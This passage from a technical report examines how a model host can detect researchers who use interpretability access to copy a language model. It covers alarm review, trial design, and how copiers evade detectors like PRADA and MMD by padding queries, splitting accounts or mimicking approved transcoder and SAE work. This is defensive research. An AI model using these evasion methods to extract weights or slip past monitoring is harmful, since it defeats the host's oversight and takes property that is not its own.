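Liu and colleagues recommend conservative thresholds, human review before enforcement, and a clear way for users to appeal. A reviewer should begin with the host's own mistakes. If many researchers triggered the same alarm on the same day, the likely cause is a model update or a change to the reference traffic. The reviewer can then check:

- which measurement set off the alarm, and which requests contributed most to it
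- whether those requests fit the declared plan
- how much of the model the user could reconstruct from everything they have received, including input-output pairs they could work out by subtraction
- whether another account has requested the missing half of those pairs

If these checks are inconclusive, the next step is to ask the researcher about specific requests, for example, "Your plan didn't mention logits. Which experiment needs all of them, and would a smaller set be enough?" An open question such as "Please explain your activity" is hard to answer, and an accusation would be unfair at this stage.

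The invented SAE project has an innocent explanation. SAE researchers often replace a model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token. Delisle and Tan call this increase in error the splice cost. A researcher measuring it has to insert reconstructed vectors into the model, and might request full logits to calculate the error. The host could calculate the error itself and return one number per token instead of 128,256 logits, which would remove most of the risk.

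A script or an early result can support the researcher's explanation. The host shouldn't require unpublished findings, and should accept a conversation with a reviewer who understands the method instead. A poor answer isn't proof of model extraction, since students may be running code they didn't write.

The response should depend on what the user could take and how well they can explain it.

| Situation | Response |
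|---|---|
| The requests fit the plan | Close the case and record the pattern so that it doesn't raise a new alarm each week |
| The requests don't fit, but they reveal little | Ask the researcher to update the plan |
| The user is close to a limit on pairs and has a plausible reason | Offer a safer way to run the experiment, such as returning averages or fewer logits |
| The user is close to a limit and hasn't answered | Pause the endpoint involved and leave the others open |
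| Strong evidence of copying | Suspend the account, preserve the log and refer the case to an independent reviewer |

In doubtful cases, slowing down the requests is better than adding noise, because a delay makes the researcher wait but leaves every number they receive correct. Dubiński and colleagues mention delays, payments and extra computation as alternatives to the noise that B4B adds.

Researchers should be able to appeal any restriction to someone who played no part in the decision. The host should tell them which requests triggered the restriction, but can keep the exact threshold secret. Ten working days might be a reasonable deadline for most appeals, but an outside evaluator testing a model before its release may need an answer in one or two, because a late decision would be useless. If the appeal succeeds, the host should remove the suspicion from the researcher's record, extend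 their access by the time they lost, and count the case as a false positive.

### A trial on real research logs

A platform that hosts open models would be a good place to measure the false positive rate. Users have little reason to steal weights they can download, so the organisers can assume nearly all the traffic is legitimate. Someone might still use the platform's free compute to distil a large model, so the organisers should ask participants what they are doing.

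A trial could run for a year:

1. The organisers recruit volunteers for each of the main methods and record their research plans.
2. They use the first six months of traffic to set thresholds for every detector, then publish the thresholds and stop changing them.
3. For the next six months, the detectors run silently, so an alarm has no effect on anyone's access.
4. The organisers add windows from staged extractions. Reviewers judge the flagged windows without knowing which ones are staged.
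5. The organisers report how many honest researchers the detectors flagged and how many the reviewers would have restricted.

The last number matters most to researchers. A detector that flags 10% of them may be acceptable if reviewers quickly clear nearly all of those flags. Without the staged extractions, reviewers could dismiss every alarm as false and seem more accurate than they are.

The trial needs many people, because windows from one project resemble each other. A standard formula gives the number of independent windows that would be equally informative:

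effective windows = *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*),

where *N* is the total number of windows, *m* is the number per researcher and *ρ* measures how alike one researcher's results are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With 40 researchers and 26 weekly windows each, *N* is 1,040. If *ρ* is 0.5, those windows are worth only about 77 independent ones. If *ρ* is 1, they are worth 40, and running the trial for longer would add nothing unless people changed projects.

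If the detectors flag none of *n* researchers, the organisers can be 95% confident that the true false-alarm rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that a detector flags fewer than 5% of researchers in six months therefore requires about 60 researchers and no false alarms. Doing this separately for six methods requires about 360 researchers, and a limit of 1% requires 300 per method. One platform may not have that many users, so several would probably have to run the same detectors and share the totals.

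For rare methods, the organisers could also rerun published experiments using the original code. The reruns would show whether a method sets off an alarm at all, but would miss the failed attempts and changes of direction in a real project. Volunteers may also be tidier than other researchers, or choose less sensitive topics because they know someone is studying their logs. A host should therefore treat the trial's result as a starting estimate and run the detectors silently on its own programme for a few months before acting on any alarm.

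## Copying disguised as ordinary research

Honest researchers trigger false alarms because their work resembles copying. A copier who knows about the detectors can exploit that resemblance by trying to look like a researcher. The disguise may require useless extra queries or rule out the most informative ones, so copying takes more queries or produces a less accurate copy. The few experiments that measure these effects all involve image classifiers or text. When the copier has access to model internals, the disguise may have neither drawback, because some approved experiments return exactly the data a copier wants.

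### The cost of hiding from PRADA

Juuti and colleagues estimated how many extra queries a copier would need to evade PRADA, which flags queries when the distances between them don't follow a bell curve. In their simulation, the copier knows the whole algorithm, including the threshold that the host would normally keep secret. The copier adds dummy queries that make the distances fit the curve but contribute nothing to the copy.

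| Classifier | Attack | Original queries | Additional queries | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Papernot | 1,600 | 14,274 | 8.9 |
| Digits | T-RND | 1,600 | 4,764 | 3.0 |
| Digits | Tramer | 10,000 | 79,980 | 8.0 |
| Road signs | Papernot | 6,680 | 41,160 | 6.2 |
| Road signs | T-RND | 6,680 | 19,986 | 3.0 |
| Road signs | Tramer | 10,000 | 99,990 | 10.0 |
| Road signs | COLOR | 6,680 | 39,972 | 6.0 |

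Hiding the attack therefore takes 3 to 10 times as many additional queries as the attack itself. Juuti and colleagues call this an estimated lower bound because they calculated which distances would satisfy PRADA, but didn't make images with those distances for the estimate. When they tried to make such images, PRADA still detected the attack if they padded it with random noise or with real images that had noise added. A more selective search slowed down after about 50 images, and eventually thousands of attempts weren't enough to find another.

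The lower bound applies only to padding. A copier can instead change the attack itself, which needs no dummy queries but may make the copy worse. T-RND made better copies than the Papernot attack, yet it needed the least padding to hide and sometimes escaped PRADA with none. A copier can also split queries among several accounts, which Juuti and colleagues concede would defeat PRADA, although vetting makes extra accounts hard to get in a research programme.

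Even a tenfold increase might not deter someone with research access. With the same overhead, a person who needed 2,000 queries to copy a grading skill would send between 8,000 and 22,000 in total, while an honest researcher running an SAE project on 500 million tokens would send about 122,000 requests of 4,096 tokens each. The real overhead for text is unknown, since PRADA barely works on text.

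### The cost of hiding from the MMD detector

Liu and colleagues tested their own detector against adaptive attacks. The detector uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to compare a window of queries with past honest traffic. The target was a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. They modified a published attack in two ways, each of which favours queries that look more like honest traffic.

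| Attack | Detected at a 5% share | Detected at 10% or more | Copy's accuracy | Copy's agreement with the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84% | 100% | 76.4% | 78.3% |
| Adaptive, first version | 70% | 100% | 67.4% | 70.1% |
| Adaptive, second version | 78% | 100% | 67.1% | 70.9% |

The disguise helped only when attack queries made up 5% of a window, and it made the copies worse. Guessing would label about half the reviews correctly. The original copy did about 26 points better than that, and the adaptive copies about 17, so the disguise removed roughly a third of the improvement over guessing.

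The fall in detection may be partly chance. If each rate comes from 50 windows, as in the main test, the detector caught 42 windows of the original attack and 35 and 39 of the two adaptive attacks. Differences that small are fairly common between samples of 50.

A 70% detection rate per window still makes it hard for a copier who needs several windows to avoid detection. If the windows were independent, the chance of escaping detection in three of them would be 0.3³, or 2.7%. The real chance is probably higher, because one person's windows tend to resemble each other.

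Liu and colleagues describe their test as representative but not exhaustive, and write that a stronger attacker could match honest traffic more closely while keeping the copy useful. They call their detector a baseline, not a complete defence against an attacker who fully adapts to it. Film reviews were also an easier case than reading questions, where the detector missed nearly all the Wikipedia text at a 5% share even when the attacker had not adapted at all.

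Khilar measured a similar trade-off for a maths skill. He trained a small model on the answers to 3,000 queries from each type of copying campaign, then tested it on school maths problems. The campaigns that escaped all his detectors improved the model at most 42% as much as an easily detected campaign did. The experiment used two random seeds and a small model that lacked the skill at the start, so it is weak evidence about a copier who wants to improve an already capable model.

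### When the best queries already look honest

In both of these tests on text, hiding made copying harder because the most useful queries for copying looked different from honest researchers' queries. In some other cases, the two look alike.

In *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019) studied Knockoff nets, an attack that copies an image classifier by sending it ordinary photographs unrelated to its task. With 100,000 photographs, their copy of a road-sign classifier reached 94.8% accuracy, compared with 98.1% for the original. They then trained a detector to tell unrelated photographs from the kind of images the classifier was built for, and it identified up to 99% of the attack queries.

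This detector works only if the copier's images come from a different source than the classifier's training data. If they come from the same source, the attack can become more effective, and Atli and colleagues write that all existing detection techniques, including their own, "are no longer applicable".

Something similar is probably true of language models. Developers train them largely on public text, and interpretability researchers also collect activations on public text. A copier who requests activations for the same documents looks like those researchers, with little harm to the copy, because ordinary text also works well for training one.

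### What covert learning proves

Better detectors might still catch a disguised copier, so it matters whether any detector could catch all of them. Canetti and Karchmer (2021), in *Covert Learning*, prove that for some kinds of function the answer is no, given an assumption from cryptography. They consider a learner who queries an unknown function while an observer sees every query and every answer. A covert learning algorithm has to meet two conditions:

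- The learner ends up with a good approximation of the function.
- The observer gains nothing beyond what they could get from random inputs and their answers.

The result closest to model extraction concerns decision trees. The function takes *n* bits as input and gives one of two answers, and the inputs that count towards accuracy are uniformly random. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner finds a rule *h* such that

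error of *h* ≤ error of the best small decision tree + ε,

where "small" means that the tree's size grows no faster than a polynomial in *n*. If the best small tree is wrong on 8% of inputs and ε is 2%, the learner's rule is wrong on at most 10%. No efficient observer can tell the learner's queries and answers from random inputs with their correct answers. This holds even if the observer has other information about the function, as the owner of a model would.

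The proof assumes that learning parity with noise is very hard. In this problem, someone has a secret string of bits, say 101. For each random input, they report whether the input and the secret both have a 1 in an odd number of positions. The input 110 shares one such position with the secret, so the answer is "odd", and 111 shares two, so the answer is "even". The answers to three suitable inputs reveal a three-bit secret through simple algebra. But if some answers are wrong, this algebra no longer works, and cryptographers know of no efficient way to recover a long secret. Canetti and Karchmer need a stronger, also unproven assumption, that even algorithms much slower than those considered efficient fail.

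If the assumption holds, any efficient monitor that accepts users who send random inputs must also accept this learner. Canetti and Karchmer mention PRADA as an example of query monitoring and write that their work "raises concerns about the efficacy of query monitor defenses".

The theorem rules out a detector that works for every kind of model and every kind of honest traffic, but a host might still have a good detector for its own model and traffic. The learner's queries look like random bit strings, not a researcher's prompts, so a host whose honest users never send random strings could flag them for that reason alone. The learner also gets a rule nearly as good as the best small decision tree, and a small decision tree is unlikely to behave much like a large language model. Finally, the theorem describes how the work grows with *n* but doesn't give the number of queries a copier would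 need for a particular model.

Detectors that keep a history of each user's queries have related limits. *Theoretically Principled Trade-Off for Stateful Defenses Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda et al.) derives upper bounds on detection rates and relates them to false positives. The attackers in that paper want to fool a model, not copy it, so the bounds don't directly apply to model extraction.

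Khilar's theoretical results are closer to monitoring in practice. Suppose a detector gives one score a week, and *D* measures how much the scores with copying differ from the scores without it. If the scores from different weeks are independent, even the best test needs about

ln(1/α) / *D*

weeks on average, where α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm. For α = 1%, the numerator is 4.6. A difference of *D* = 0.5 takes about nine weeks to detect, and *D* = 0.1 takes about 46. A copier who reduces the difference without removing it therefore gains time, which may be enough to finish.

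He also calculates how much a copier can take before detection becomes likely. In the chatbot traffic he studied, 1.48% of ordinary queries fell in the region useful for copying a skill. Over 12 weeks and 19,680 queries, a copier whose queries matched ordinary traffic would send about 291 useful ones. The copier could add only about 51 more before a monitor that knew which accounts to watch would probably detect the copying.

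This is encouraging for the host of a general chatbot, because few queries from honest users would help someone copy the model. In a research programme, the share of honest users' queries that would help can be far higher. It could be 100% for someone with approval to train a transcoder on a model's activations.

### When an approved method needs the same data

Someone copying an MLP can run the same experiment as a researcher training a transcoder for it. Their logs can then be identical, because the two users differ only in what they do with the data after it leaves the server.

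This puts a limit on every detector that works from the log. Suppose 20% of honest researchers train transcoders, and a detector flags a fraction *r* of the logs that this work produces. It flags copiers who do the same work at the same rate. The honest transcoder researchers alone then give it an overall false positive rate of at least 0.2*r*. If the host accepts a false positive rate of 1%, *r* can be at most 5%, so the detector misses at least 95% of those copiers. In general,

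detection rate ≤ false positive rate / share of honest researchers using the method.

Khilar proves a similar result for groups of accounts in weekly traffic. The table gives the highest possible detection rates for copiers whose logs look exactly like those of an approved method.

| Share of honest researchers using the method | At a 1% false positive rate | At a 5% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
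| 2% | 50% | No limit |
| 10% | 10% | 50% |
| 20% | 5% | 25% |
| 50% | 2% | 10% |

The host can catch a higher share of the copiers who imitate rare methods, but only by also flagging more of the few researchers who use those methods. To catch half the copiers who imitate a method that 2% of researchers use, the host would have to flag half of the researchers who use it.

A reviewer who looks only at the log can't do any better. Suppose a programme has 40 honest transcoder researchers and two copiers doing the same work. Each person has a 2 in 42 chance of being a copier, about 5%, and reading their requests more carefully won't change that. More data won't help either, because *D* is zero and the waiting time has no limit.

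How far this argument reaches depends on what the copier wants. The entries below are inferences from what each method needs.

| The copier's aim | Approved work that needs the same data | What might still differ in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Copy one MLP | Training a transcoder for it | Nothing |
| Reproduce one layer's activations | Training an SAE on that layer | Nothing |
| Copy one narrow skill, such as grading answers | Testing how the model grades answers | Possibly nothing |
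| Solve for the final weight table | Very few projects | The number of rows the user could solve |
| Copy every block | A few large projects | The number of layers |

Log monitoring therefore works best against a copier who wants more than any ordinary project would need. It may also catch copiers who carelessly request things their supposed project doesn't require, but a host can't count on that carelessness. A researcher could also collect activations with no plan to copy the model, then decide a year later to train a copy on them.

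### Controls that don't depend on spotting the copier

A copier who stays within an approved plan can take only what the plan allows, so the host can try to reduce the possible loss without knowing who is copying.

The simplest way is to limit the total volume. *OML* (2024), a paper on distributing models while their owners keep control, proves that no scheme of this kind can be perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited queries. It also derives a cap on the number of authorised answers *N*:

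*N* < *c* (*d* + log(1/δ)) / ε²,

where *d* measures the model's complexity, ε is how close the copy may come to the original, δ is a probability of failure and *c* is a constant. Preventing a rough copy requires a lower cap than preventing only a very accurate one. For a complex model, where *d* dominates, raising ε from 5% to 20% cuts the cap to a sixteenth.

This formula would be hard to turn into a limit for a large language model, because both *c* and *d* are difficult to estimate. The cap also applies to the number of answers, not the number of values in each one. Limits on input-output pairs can protect the final weight table, but they can't protect an MLP if the host has agreed to let someone train a transcoder on it, because the training already takes more pairs than the limits allow.

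The host could instead make broad access harder. B4B does this with noise that grows as a user covers more of the vector space. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022) proposes making users solve a computing puzzle before they can read a prediction. Unlike noise, a puzzle leaves the answers correct, which suits research. But an honest SAE project covers as much of the space as a copier does, so it would face the same noise or puzzles, and a company trying to copy a valuable model can probably afford more computing than a university group.

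Noise may also be a weak deterrent. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) considers classifiers whose owner randomly changes some answers. For one extraction strategy, the noise multiplies the number of queries needed by only a logarithmic factor, which grows slowly. Nobody seems to have established an equivalent result for activations, but a host shouldn't assume that a little noise makes copying impractical.

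Narrowing the approved task is more promising, because it changes what the user receives. Atli and colleagues found that Knockoff nets became less effective when the classifier returned only its predicted class instead of a probability for every class, and when the copier's queries were less varied. A host can narrow a research task similarly by training a transcoder on its own server or by returning only a finished measurement.

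Research on fairness audits offers some theoretical support for this. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) restricts the auditor to one narrow type of query, about how a model treats different groups. It proves that finding a small set of these queries that identifies the model is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

However, the answers can still reveal a lot about the model. In one of the paper's examples, the auditor knows that the model is one of 1,000 candidates, and the audit removes about 5.64 bits of uncertainty. That cuts the number of candidates by a factor of about 50 (2^5.64), leaving around 20. So even after narrowing a task, a host should measure how good a copy someone could train from the permitted answers.

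Narrow tasks also make exploratory research harder, because a researcher limited to a fixed list of measurements can't investigate an unexpected result that requires other measurements. For some projects the host will have to release raw vectors, and it must then rely on knowing who the researcher is and what they have agreed to.

A contract offers little protection unless the host verifies researchers' identities. The campaigns that Anthropic reported in February 2026 violated its terms of service and regional restrictions, and the copiers used fraudulent accounts. A research programme can do better by making agreements with universities as well as individuals. The agreements could forbid training a replacement model, require secure storage, set a date for deleting the vectors, and let the host inspect what the researcher trained on them. By inspecting it, the host could tell a transcoder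 from a copied MLP, which it can't do from the query log.

There seems to be no published evidence on how well such agreements deter copying. They probably work best on people with a reputation and a job to lose, and they can't recover vectors that someone has already passed on. The host therefore needs to decide whether it trusts a researcher with the raw data before it sends any. If it doesn't, it should offer the narrower version of the experiment.
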